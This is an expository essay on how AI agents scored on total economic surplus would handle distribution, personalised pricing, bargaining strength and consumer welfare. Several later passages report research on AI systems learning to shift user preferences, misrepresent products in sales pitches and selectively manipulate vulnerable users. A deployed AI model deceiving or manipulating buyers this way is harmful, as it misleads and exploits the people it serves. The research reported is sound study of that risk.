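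### When the sum is consistent

All these contradictions disappear if people have quasi-linear utility. This means that a person's wellbeing can be written as

u = m + φ(x)

where x is the amount of the good in question, φ(x) is its value to her in money, and m is the money she has left for everything else. Her income doesn't affect φ, so she would pay exactly as much to get the good as she would accept to give it up. Moving a dollar from one person to another changes neither person's valuation of the good. Each option then has a single total, the sum of everyone's φ(x) and m, and the agent gets the same ranking wherever it starts.

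The assumption is plainly false for most goods. Glick and colleagues point out that it implies someone who buys one pizza a week on an income of $100 would still buy exactly one on $100,000. Blackorby and Donaldson give a somewhat weaker condition for avoiding contradictions across all goods, but it still requires people to have almost identical preferences. In effect, rich and poor would have to divide each extra dollar among goods in the same way.

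For small purchases, though, the error is tiny. Robert Willig derived a rule of thumb in *Consumer's Surplus Without Apology* (1976). Let η be the percentage by which demand for the good rises when income rises by 1%. Then, approximately,

error as a share of surplus = (η / 2) × (surplus / income)

If η is 1 and the buyer in the $70 sale earns $40,000 a year, the error on her $30 surplus is about one cent. If she also has a cheap lease on her home that gives her a surplus of $12,000 a year, the error on that surplus is 15%, so she would need about $13,800 to give up the lease but would pay only about $10,200 to keep it. If a developer would gain $12,000 from moving her out, whether the move creates net value depends on which of these two figures the agent uses.

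The gap can be larger still for health. A woman with $500 can offer no more than $500 for a medicine that would save her life, though no sum might persuade her to go without it. Wages raise a related problem, since a change in pay is itself a change in income. An agent that buys office supplies can safely add up surplus, but for one that allocates housing, medical care or jobs, the total may depend on whether it counts what people would pay for something or what they would accept to go without it.

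Glick and colleagues want competition authorities to stop using surplus altogether. They say that welfare economists abandoned it decades ago but antitrust economists did not follow. Their 2022 paper notes that the gap between the two amounts can be almost as large as the surplus in Willig's own figures. That case requires demand to rise five times as fast as income and the surplus to equal 15% of income, which few consumer goods come near. Their technical objections are therefore strongest for large losses and for close decisions, where a small error can change the answer. They would have authorities consider evidence on everything that affects wellbeing, including inequality and unemployment. But they don't say how to weigh these against each other, so an agent would still need a rule for adding them up.

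### Whether losses even out

Choosing by net gain leaves some people worse off, even when the sum is perfectly consistent. The traditional defence is that this matters less over many decisions, because those who lose from one will gain from others. Hicks argued in *The Rehabilitation of Consumers' Surplus* (1941) that if a society keeps choosing the more efficient option, almost everyone will probably be better off eventually. In *Three Basic Postulates for Applied Welfare Economics* (1971), Arnold Harberger asked economists to adopt a convention of normally adding up costs and benefits without regard to who receives them.

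The defence works well when people regularly change places. Suppose each decision gives one of two people $3 and costs the other $2, and a coin toss determines who wins. Each person has a 50% chance of being behind after one decision, 17% after ten, and about 2% after a hundred. Karl Llewellyn, who led the drafting of America's main commercial statute, saw contract law this way. Merchants both buy and sell, so a rule that favoured sellers would cost the same merchants money when they bought.

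It fails when the same people keep losing:

| Ann's chance of winning each decision | Ann's average result after 100 decisions | Ben's average result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +$50 | +$50 | +$100 |
| 40% | $0 | +$100 | +$100 |
| 30% | −$50 | +$150 | +$100 |

An agent that looked only at the total could not tell these cases apart. At 30%, making more decisions leaves Ann worse off, and an AI agent can make a hundred decisions in the time a government takes to make one.

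There is also reason to expect the same people to lose repeatedly, since the agent measures gains by what people can pay. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) discusses a review of cost-benefit analysis in criminal justice, which found that the method would move police from poor neighbourhoods to wealthy ones. If an agent reassigned patrols every week by this method, the poor neighbourhoods would lose every week. Manski adds that theorists now give little attention to the imaginary redistribution behind the compensation tests, but that applied work still relies on it.

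The size of each gain or loss matters as well as its frequency. Glick and Lozada report that no economist on a panel surveyed by the University of Chicago in 2012 disagreed that free trade brings long-run gains larger than any losses. But for a worker who loses a $50,000 job, the savings from slightly cheaper shirts are small compared with the lost income.

Hicks recognised in 1939 that economic progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims". He didn't think losers always deserve payment, but he advised economists to consider each reform together with a way of compensating them, and to count what the compensation would cost. Governments find this slow and expensive. A trading agent can sometimes pay the loser at once, as when one holiday-booking assistant pays another to give way. If it pays enough, the change is an actual Pareto improvement and, as Just and colleagues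 show, the Scitovsky reversal can't occur. When the agent can't pay, it could at least keep a record of who has gained and lost from its decisions, so that its principal or a regulator can see whether the losses are evening out.

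## Who gets the gains and whose money counts

A surplus score adds up dollars of gain without regard to who receives them. An agent that recorded who gained and lost from its decisions would therefore collect information the score does not use. The score also measures each person's gain by what she would pay, and a rich person can pay more than a poor one for something she needs less. These problems are separate, because gains can be split unevenly between two people with equal incomes, and a rich buyer can outbid a poor one even if every deal splits its gains equally.

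### The same total, divided differently

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash set prices for two competing sellers. In one market the sellers offer identical goods, and whoever charges less gets all the customers. Each of 1,000 units costs 0.10 to supply and is worth 0.36 to its buyer. At any price up to 0.36, all the units sell, so total surplus is 1,000 × (0.36 − 0.10) = 260 per period.

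The same model produced very different prices depending on how the researchers connected it to the market. In one set-up, each agent saw the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every period. In the other, it saw only a summary of its own results and chose a mix of prices to use for the next 25 or 50 periods. The researchers also ran both kinds of set-up in a market for differentiated goods, using Fish and colleagues' demand formula, in which customers drop out as prices rise.

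| Market | What the agents saw | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical goods | All prices | 39 | 221 | 260 |
| Identical goods | Summary of own results | 247 | 13 | 260 |
| Differing goods | All prices | 33.7 | 67.4 | 101.1 |
| Differing goods | Summary of own results | 66.1 | 49.0 | 115.1 |
| Differing goods | (Ordinary competition, calculated) | 71.5 | 44.6 | 116.1 |

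An agent scored on total surplus would have no preference between the first two rows, although buyers get more than six times as much in the second. In the market for differing goods, high prices lower the score, but only weakly. When the agents see all prices, the total is 13% lower than under ordinary competition, while buyers lose 53% of their surplus. Most of what buyers lose goes to the sellers and so cancels out of the score.

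### What the seller knows about its buyers

The division of gains also depends on what the seller knows about buyers. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, studied a seller without competitors who can sort buyers into groups and charge each group a different price. In an example from the paper's 2013 version, 75 people each want one item that costs nothing to supply. Fifteen of them would pay $1, fifteen would pay $2, and so on up to $5. If the seller can't tell the buyers apart, its best single price is $3, at which it sells 45 items for a total of $135 and buyers get a surplus of $45.

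Now suppose a platform sorts the buyers for the seller as follows:

1. The first group contains all fifteen $1 buyers and three of each other kind. The seller can charge $1 and sell 27 items, or charge $3 and sell nine. It earns $27 either way, so it loses nothing by charging $1.
2. The next group contains twelve $2 buyers and eight each of the $3, $4 and $5 buyers. The seller earns $72 whether it charges $2 or $3, so it can charge $2.
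3. The remaining twelve buyers, four each of the $3, $4 and $5 kinds, pay $3.

Everyone now buys. The seller still earns $135, and the buyers' surplus doubles to $90.

| What the seller knows | Seller | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $135 | $45 | $180 |
| What each buyer would pay | $225 | $0 | $225 |
| Groups chosen to help buyers | $135 | $90 | $225 |
| Groups chosen to minimise the total | $135 | $0 | $135 |

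Bergemann and colleagues proved that information can produce any outcome within three limits. Buyers can't be worse off than if they bought nothing, the seller earns at least its single-price profit, and their combined gains can't exceed what a sale to everyone would create. A platform's agent whose goal is total surplus would avoid the last row of the table, but it would rank the second and third rows equally.

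The grouping that helps buyers is hard to maintain because it places people with identical tastes in different groups. Of two buyers who value a product at $5, one might pay $1 and the other $3, so buyers have a reason to disguise themselves. Competition reduces the problem. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris later found, in *On the Alignment of Consumer Surplus and Total Surplus*, that when sellers compete on price and buyers know their own values, the information that is best for buyers also maximises total surplus.

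Real sellers have to estimate what people would pay. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, worked with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. They offered new customers random prices and trained a model to predict each firm's response to a price from the details it gave when registering. According to the model, the most profitable single price was $327. Personalised prices would raise profit by a further 19% and cut buyers' average surplus by 25%, from about $95 to $71. Buyers as a group would lose more than the seller gained, so total surplus would fall, even though 63% of buyers would pay less than $327.

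In a follow-up trial with new customers, ZipRecruiter capped the personalised prices at $499. These prices brought in $41.59 per potential customer, compared with $37.79 at a flat price of $249, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The cap limited buyers' estimated loss of surplus to 2% relative to a single price of $327, but the loss was 11% relative to $249, the single price ZipRecruiter actually charged.

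Whether buyers as a group do better also depends on how one averages their gains. Suppose two buyers gain $10 and $90 under a single price, and $25 and $55 under personalised prices. The ordinary average falls from $50 to $40. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two gains multiplied together, rises from $30 to about $37 because it gives more weight to small gains. For ZipRecruiter's uncapped prices, Dubé and Misra found that the geometric mean rises by 1% and the harmonic mean, which gives small gains even more weight, rises by 39%. These buyers are firms, and a firm that gains little from the service isn't necessarily poor, although smaller firms did tend to get the lower prices.

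Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes a similar pattern in ride-hailing. Personalised fares would raise the platform's profit by about 8% and lower riders' total surplus by 2% to 3%, but 62.5% of riders would be better off. Personalisation would also lead to more rides, so rejecting it on distributional grounds would mean giving up some real gains.

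Buyers usually can't see what others pay for the same product. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes an investigation in which 437 volunteers shopped for the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one Washington supermarket, a dozen eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79 depending on the shopper. Instacart said the differences came from random tests that used no personal data, and it soon ended the tests.

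Candelon and colleagues also cite an Oxford study of 258 Uber drivers in Britain. Uber began setting fares with a new algorithm in 2023. Trips then cost passengers more, but drivers earned less. Their hourly pay before costs, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than £22 to a little over £19. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. A system that sets both the fare and the driver's pay can widen the gap between them without the passenger or the driver knowing.

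### Better agents get better prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether a stronger AI model would win a larger share for the person it represents. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents haggled over the employees' real belongings without consulting them. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

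Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable, since the average price was about $20. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. The estimates may be somewhat high, because stronger agents might also have found better opportunities.

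The extra $27 for the bike is a transfer from the buyer to the seller, so both sales would get the same surplus score. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Those deals added to the total surplus if they would not otherwise have happened, but not if Opus agents took them from Haiku users who wanted them just as much.

People with the weaker agent did not appear to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that chance could explain. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change prices, so people could not make up for a weaker model that way.

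If stronger models cost more to run, such an advantage could leave everyone worse off. Suppose a buyer and a seller each pay $1 extra for the better model. On an average item, the seller's upgrade raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, so the price rises by only $0.23, but together they have spent $2 more on computing. Each still has a reason to upgrade, because whoever keeps the weaker model loses more than the $1 saved.

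### When a rich buyer outbids a poor one

A courier has time for one more delivery tonight and charges $20, which just covers the cost. One customer earns $15,000 a year and would pay $60 to get her asthma medicine tonight. Another earns $240,000 and would pay $150 to get wine for a party. Delivering the medicine would create a surplus of $40 and delivering the wine would create $130, so an agent that maximises total surplus delivers the wine.

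The measurement is accurate. Nobody has lied, no outsider is harmed, and the courier is not overcharging. An auction for the slot would produce the same result. The offers differ because a dollar matters more to the first customer than to the second. Paying $60 may mean skipping meals for the first, while the second might not notice $150 on her bill. If they had each other's incomes, the woman with asthma might offer $1,000.

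Welfare economists correct for this with a welfare weight, a number that says how much one more dollar to a given person counts in the social total. The usual formula is

weight = (reference income / person's income)^e

The reference income is often the national median. The exponent e sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. When e is 0, all dollars count equally, and the result is ordinary total surplus. When e is 1, a dollar counts half as much for someone with twice the income, which is equivalent to comparing gains as shares of income. The medicine customer is offering 0.4% of her annual income and the wine customer about 0.06%.

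With a reference income of $60,000, the choice looks like this:

| e | Weight at $15,000 | Weight at $240,000 | Medicine ($40) | Wine ($130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 80 | 65 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 160 | 32.5 |
| 1.3 | 6.06 | 0.165 | 243 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.125 | 320 | 16 |

The medicine is the better choice at any value of e above about 0.43, so people who disagree widely about e can still agree on this case, though they would disagree about closer ones.

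Surveys of life satisfaction can help estimate how much less an extra dollar does for a richer person, but not how much a society should care about one person's gain compared with another's. In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) argues that an AI system maximises one measurable objective while the people it affects have many conflicting ones. Judging the system therefore requires deciding explicitly how to trade off their gains and losses, and he wants the public to decide this democratically. An agent that adds up unweighted dollars still makes this trade-off, because it counts every dollar equally (e = 0).

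### What governments do

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for assessing public spending, allows officials to apply welfare weights. It sets e at 1.3 and compares the median income of the affected group with the national median, after adjusting for household size. A pound to a group with half the national median income counts as £2.46, and a pound to a group with twice the median counts as 41p. Officials who use weights must show the unweighted figures alongside the weighted ones, so that ministers can see how much of the result comes from the weights.

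The British government isn't consistent about the exponent, which also affects how much weight to give people in the future, who will probably be richer. For that purpose, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* uses 1.0 and lists published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.0, a pound to the poorer group would count as £2.

American guidance has changed more abruptly. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's manual for assessing regulations. According to *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025), the November 2023 revision gave agencies the option of using weights based on how the value of money falls as income rises, with a suggested exponent of 1.4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 until the budget office withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the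 2003 version. Under that version, agencies should describe who gains and loses separately from the main calculation. An agent that followed official American practice would have had to change twice in about fifteen months how it values poor people's gains.

Applying distributional weights also requires knowing who finally receives a benefit. If a new bus route makes a poor neighbourhood more convenient, landlords may raise rents and take most of the gain. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines this kind of pass-through from one market to another. A trading agent has the same problem whenever it deals with a company, because the money may go to rich shareholders, low-paid staff or a pension fund.

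### What a weighted goal would make an agent do

Governments use weights to choose between projects. An agent that maximized the weighted total would also apply the weights to prices. Suppose the seller in the $70 sale earns $240,000, the buyer earns $15,000 and e is 1. Each dollar off the price subtracts 0.25 from the weighted total for the seller's loss and adds 4 for the buyer's gain. The seller's agent would therefore cut the price to $40, then to zero, and then pay the buyer to take the item. It would stop only when the two had roughly equal incomes.

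The agent would also tolerate enormous waste. Because it counts a dollar to the buyer sixteen times as much as a dollar to the seller, it would take $100 from the seller even if only $7 reached the buyer. It would have a reason to steal from rich people in general. Nobody would hire such an agent, and a society in which agents behaved this way would soon have little left to redistribute.

A more modest version would use weights only to decide who gets something scarce, such as the courier's last slot, and leave prices alone. The agent would still need to know its customers' incomes. Customers would have a reason to understate them, and a seller that learned the true figures could raise its profit by charging rich customers more.

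### Leaving distribution to taxes

Many economists would rather have agents increase the total gains and leave their distribution to taxes and benefits. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the best-known argument for this in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). Their paper is about legal rules, such as how much compensation a court awards, but the reasoning also applies to prices.

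Suppose sellers' agents everywhere charge richer customers more, so that a person's purchases over a year cost an extra 5 cents for every extra dollar she earns. If she earned $1,000 from overtime, her purchases would cost $50 more. An income tax 5 percentage points higher would also take $50, so both policies discourage work equally. But the higher prices also prevent some sales. If a surcharge raises the price of the $70 item to $105, the buyer who would pay up to $100 won't buy it, and $60 of surplus is lost. The tax would not prevent this sale. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that an income tax could achieve the same redistribution as any such rule with less waste.

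This is a strong reply to the weighted goal. A tax office already has records of people's incomes, can consider all of a person's circumstances together, and answers to voters. The agent can then concentrate on estimating values and costs, which is hard enough. The argument holds even if taxes cause waste, because the two policies being compared discourage work by the same amount.

The argument depends on the tax change actually happening. If it doesn't, the poor are compensated only hypothetically, as in the Kaldor test. If it does, some of the money will be lost in the transfer, which Arthur Okun's *Equality and Efficiency* (1975) compares to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. Suppose an agent's decision gains rich people $100 and costs poor people $90. If a fifth of the money leaks out, delivering $90 to the poor costs the rich $112.50. The decision raises total surplus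 by $10, but the winners can't fully repay the losers out of their gains.

Nathaniel Hendren used this idea to calculate weights in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020). Each person's weight is what it costs the government to give someone at that income level one more dollar through the tax system, including the effects on how much people work. He estimated from American tax records that a dollar of surplus for the poor should count about 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar for the rich. The tax argument, when done carefully, therefore supports some weighting, but much less than the sixteen-to-one ratio in the courier example. Even at two to one, the medicine scores 80 and the wine 130, so the agent still delivers the wine.

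The defence of that choice is that a cash benefit would help the poor customer more, because she could spend it on whatever she needs most. This is convincing as a policy for the whole year, but it does not help her tonight unless the cash has already arrived. An agent choosing between two deliveries can judge whether it has reason to think it has.

Sometimes no suitable tax system exists. If an American firm's agent bargains down a supplier in Kenya, the American government can tax the firm's extra profit, but it is unlikely to send the money to Kenya. Other losses are too hard to detect, as in Project Deal, where people who paid $2.45 more because they had a weaker agent did not know it, so no tax office could find them. Income taxes also treat people with equal incomes alike, even if one is ill and needs far more money.

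### Redistributing through the market itself

Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour (2021) addressed these gaps in *Redistribution through Markets*. They work out which rules produce the highest welfare when an authority controls the rules of one market but not the tax system. Welfare here counts a dollar for more when it goes to someone who needs it more. The authority knows that money matters more to some participants than to others, but it can't observe who they are, only how people respond to the prices it sets.

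If sellers are generally poorer than buyers, the best rules can set the price buyers pay above the price sellers receive. The authority shares the proceeds among the sellers as a fixed payment. For example, suppose 100 well-off buyers have values spread evenly from $0 to $100, and 100 poor sellers have costs spread evenly over the same range. At a single price of $50, about 50 sales take place. If buyers pay $55 and sellers receive $45, there are about 45 sales. The gap brings in $450, which gives each of the 100 sellers $4.50, including those who sell nothing.

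| Rule | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $50 | $1,250 | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| Buyers pay $55, sellers receive $45 | $1,012.50 | $1,462.50 | $2,475 |

Buyers lose $237.50 and sellers gain $212.50. The remaining $25 is surplus lost because some sales no longer happen. The change is worthwhile if a dollar counts for at least 12% more when it goes to a seller. An authority that maximised unweighted surplus would reject it because of the $25 loss. Small gaps usually cause small losses, because the first sales to disappear are those that created almost no surplus. A wider gap would also stop sales that create more surplus, so the loss grows faster than the gap.

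When the inequality is among the buyers, Dworczak and colleagues find that a low price with rationing can be best. A courier company might sell some evening slots at a high guaranteed price and others at a low price by lottery. Richer customers will tend to pay the guaranteed price and poorer ones will tend to enter the lottery, so the company helps poorer customers without asking what anyone earns. But some slots will go to people who have little use for them, and the woman who needs her medicine might lose the draw. The method is therefore worthwhile only if inequality is large and people's choices are a good indication of how much money they have.

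AI agents could make those choices much less informative. A human customer may pay for the guaranteed slot to avoid the trouble of entering a lottery, but a rich customer's agent can enter every draw with almost no effort and buy a guaranteed slot only if it loses. To prevent this, the company would have to make each customer commit to one option before the draw and check that nobody enters twice.

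## When paying for something does not mean benefiting from it

Welfare weights adjust for how much money a buyer has, but they still assume that whatever she buys is good for her. Total surplus makes the same assumption. In the $70 sale, it records a $30 benefit to the buyer without asking what the item does for her. The argument behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. The buyer knows what is good for her.
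2. She chooses accordingly.
3. The seller did not create the want that the purchase satisfies.
4. So if she gives up $70 for the item when she could have kept the money, having the item is better for her than having the $70.

The assumption that people benefit from what they pay for is close enough to true for bread, bus tickets and printer paper, and the buyer knows far more about her own life than any agent does. But an agent rewarded for surplus has no reason to avoid the cases where the assumption fails, and in some of them surplus is unusually easy to raise.

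### Costs to a later self

An internality is a harm that people cause themselves, usually in the future, and do not fully consider when they choose. Smoking is the standard example. Some internalities come from ignorance of the harm, and others from weak self-control in people who know about it.

Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky estimated the internality of sugary drinks in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019). Their benchmark, as *Designing a Just Soda Tax* describes it, is what people would drink if they had a nutritionist's knowledge and perfect self-control. They surveyed American households on their nutrition knowledge and self-control, matched the answers to records of their purchases, and concluded that the average household would buy about a third less under that benchmark. They then calculated the price rise that would reduce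 purchases by the same amount. The drinks cost about 3.6 cents an ounce, and purchases fall by about 1.4% for each 1% rise in price, so the equivalent price rise is roughly 0.9 cents an ounce, or 11 cents for a 12-ounce can.

Suppose a can costs $1.00 to supply and sells at that price. A shopper who would pay $1.05 appears to gain 5 cents, but subtracting the 11-cent internality leaves her with a 6-cent loss. A shopper who would pay $1.50 still gains 39 cents. So the correction rules out only sales to shoppers who would pay less than $1.11.

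The estimate depends on separating mistakes from tastes. The researchers adjusted for how much people said they liked the drinks, but any difference in taste that the survey missed would count as a mistake. *Sin Taxes*, a summary of this research, reports that Americans with lower incomes consume more of these drinks, know less about nutrition and report less self-control. Welfare weights would increase the resulting error. With a weight of 4, an agent would score the $1.05 shopper's can at +20 cents when the corrected figure is −24 cents.

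Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. This lets them avoid deciding for themselves what is good for her. Suppose a diner would pay up to $8 for dessert if she orders it before the meal, and up to $12 if the waiter brings the trolley to her table. At $7 she buys it either way, so the dessert benefits her by between $1 and $5. At $13 she never buys it. At $10 she buys it only from the trolley, so the rule doesn't determine whether buying it benefits her.

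Bernheim and Rangel show that no other criterion can settle more cases without overruling some of people's choices. An analyst can narrow the range by excluding choices based on a clear misunderstanding, such as a misread price. An agent could apply the rule to the $7 dessert without much trouble. At $10 it would have to ask her, and her answer might depend on whether the trolley was already there.

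### Products that people use and wish away

Measured surplus can be positive for students who use social media even when it makes them worse off, although they may know their interests and choose sensibly. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked active users of TikTok or Instagram to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks under different conditions. The researchers might later make participants offers based on their answers, so the answers had real stakes. They told the students that a university-wide deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

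| Condition | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quit when the other participants have been paid to quit too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Have everyone quit, themselves included | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The top row is the standard measure of consumer surplus, and by that measure TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user. The sign changes in the bottom row because the alternative is different. Set the value of a world without the app at zero. Let u(1) be what a student gets from using it when others do, and u(0) what she gets from staying off it when others use it. The apps are free, so

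standard surplus = u(1) − u(0)

value to her of the app's existence = u(1)

For TikTok, the first is $55 and the second is −$24, so u(0) is −$79. On average, a user is $24 worse off than if nobody had TikTok, but would be $79 worse off as the only person without it. She therefore has reason to use it even though she would prefer that it did not exist. Inferring benefit from purchase thus requires the further assumption that a buyer who goes without a product is as well off as she would be if it did not exist.

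Fear of missing out seems to explain most of this. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that it was the most common reason for staying among users who wanted an app gone, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Non-users wanted the apps gone even more, and including them raises the average payment for a campus-wide shutdown to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Map apps, which have no social side, kept a large positive value even when everyone would lose them together.

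The figures warrant some caution. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually keen to quit. The answers about TikTok are also somewhat inconsistent. Sixty per cent of its users would pay for four weeks without it on campus, but only 33 per cent said they would rather live in a world without it. Many of them may have wanted a break from TikTok without wanting it gone for good.

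In an earlier experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The typical user wanted about $100 to do this. Those who left had about an hour more free time a day, spent more time with friends and family, and knew less about the news. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, found smaller effects in two larger trials before the 2020 election. Quitting Facebook for six weeks improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations relative to quitting for one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041.

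These improvements are small, and a mood index may leave out things people reasonably value, such as knowing what is going on. Still, losing something worth $100 a month would not normally leave people slightly happier.

Firms can profit from the difference between the two measures. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, marking out anyone without an iPhone. If a seller's agent makes life without a product $10 worse, standard surplus rises by $10 for every user, although nobody has gained anything. Scoring the agent's action as a loss requires comparing the present with a world in which the product does not exist, which is much harder to observe than one customer going without it.

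A student's agent can't get her out of the trap by acting alone, because cancelling her account would leave her $55 worse off. Agents could in principle arrange a joint exit, since each could easily find out whether the others' principals would leave too. But the table's middle row suggests such a deal would be fragile. TikTok users still wanted $39 to stay away even when the other participants were paid to quit, so each would be tempted to go back.

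### Wants that the seller makes

If a seller persuades a buyer to want an item more, measured surplus rises even though the item is the same. Advertisers have long tried to do this, but an AI agent can do it in a separate conversation with each customer and learn by trial and error what works on which customers.

An AI system can learn to change what a user wants even if nobody intends it to, as Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Designers usually train a system as if the user's preferences were fixed, and they reward it for satisfying whatever preferences she has at each step. If the system's actions also change those preferences, it can earn the same reward by giving her more of what she wants or by making her want what is easy to supply.

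Scoring the agent by the buyer's original tastes would remove its incentive to change them, but it would also rule out much ordinary learning. Suppose a music lesson costs $40 to provide. A beginner would pay $30 for one, and after ten lessons she would pay $80. Each lesson loses $10 of value by her original tastes and gains $40 by her later ones. The numbers could be the same for sessions on a gambling site. Most people would want an agent to encourage the music and not the gambling, so neither set of tastes gives the right answer in both cases.

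Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and each either allowed influence that people would object to or made the system too cautious to be much use. Perrier argues that satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent to satisfying one that a person formed for herself. That fits the gambling site, but a good music teacher also induces a preference. The difference probably lies in how the change came about and whether the student understood it and would approve of it, neither of which can be inferred from her willingness to pay.

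Lying is a cruder way to raise demand, and El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to sell also teaches it to lie. The title comes from an essay on how competition pushes everyone towards results that nobody wants. The sales experiment worked like this:

1. A small open model, Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products listed on Amazon. Its instructions were to stay truthful.
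2. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personal backgrounds, read both pitches, gave their thoughts and picked one.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' thoughts.
4. The trained model then competed with its untrained self on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked each pitch against the product's real description.

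| Model | Training | Contests won against untrained model | Pitches with a misrepresentation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Pitches and thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Pitches and thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one case, the untrained model did not say what a watch case was made of, while a trained one praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description did not mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

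Misrepresentation increased in all four rows, but by at most about five pitches in a thousand. The paper's headline figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training methods. Qwen's misrepresentations rose most in relative terms, but its sales hardly improved, so this experiment is weak evidence that lying won customers. The changes in other settings were larger and less consistent. When El and Zou trained the models to write popular social media posts, Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

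The simulated customers never received a product, so the training never penalized a false claim. An agent rewarded for measured surplus at the moment of sale would have the same problem. If falsely adding the word "silicone" raises what a buyer would pay from $15 to $18, the agent gets credit for $3 of value that she will never receive. Scoring the agent on what buyers think after using the product would reduce the incentive to lie, except where buyers would never discover the lie.

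Averages can also hide the worst behaviour. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate only them, so a test on typical customers would have found nothing wrong.

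### Posner, Dworkin and Sen

Philosophers and lawyers argued over a goal much like total surplus long before anyone could set it as a machine's objective. Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, defended it in *Utilitarianism, Economics, and Legal Theory* (1979). He proposed that the law should maximise wealth, meaning the value of everything people have, measured by what people would pay for a thing or, if they already own it, the price they would ask to sell it.

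Posner knew that wealth is different from happiness and thought the difference was a strength of his theory. A utilitarian has to count the pleasure of a thief who enjoys his loot more than the owner did. In Posner's system, a person who wants something has to offer to pay for it, and he can usually do so only if he has supplied something other people want. The system therefore rewards working and keeping promises. Posner later added that people could be said to consent to efficient rules, even when a rule goes against them, just as someone who buys a lottery ticket consents to the risk of losing.

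Ronald Dworkin replied with a story in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). Derek is poor and ill, and a book is one of his few comforts, but he would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it on the off chance that he'll read it some day. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, who pays nothing, and wealth goes up by $1.

Dworkin could find no respect in which the transfer was good, which is a stronger objection than saying that the injustice of the theft outweighs the dollar. If wealth were one value among several, the transfer would be at least slightly good in one respect. Wealth may still be a useful means to other things, but then its defenders have to say what those things are and show that more wealth brings them about.

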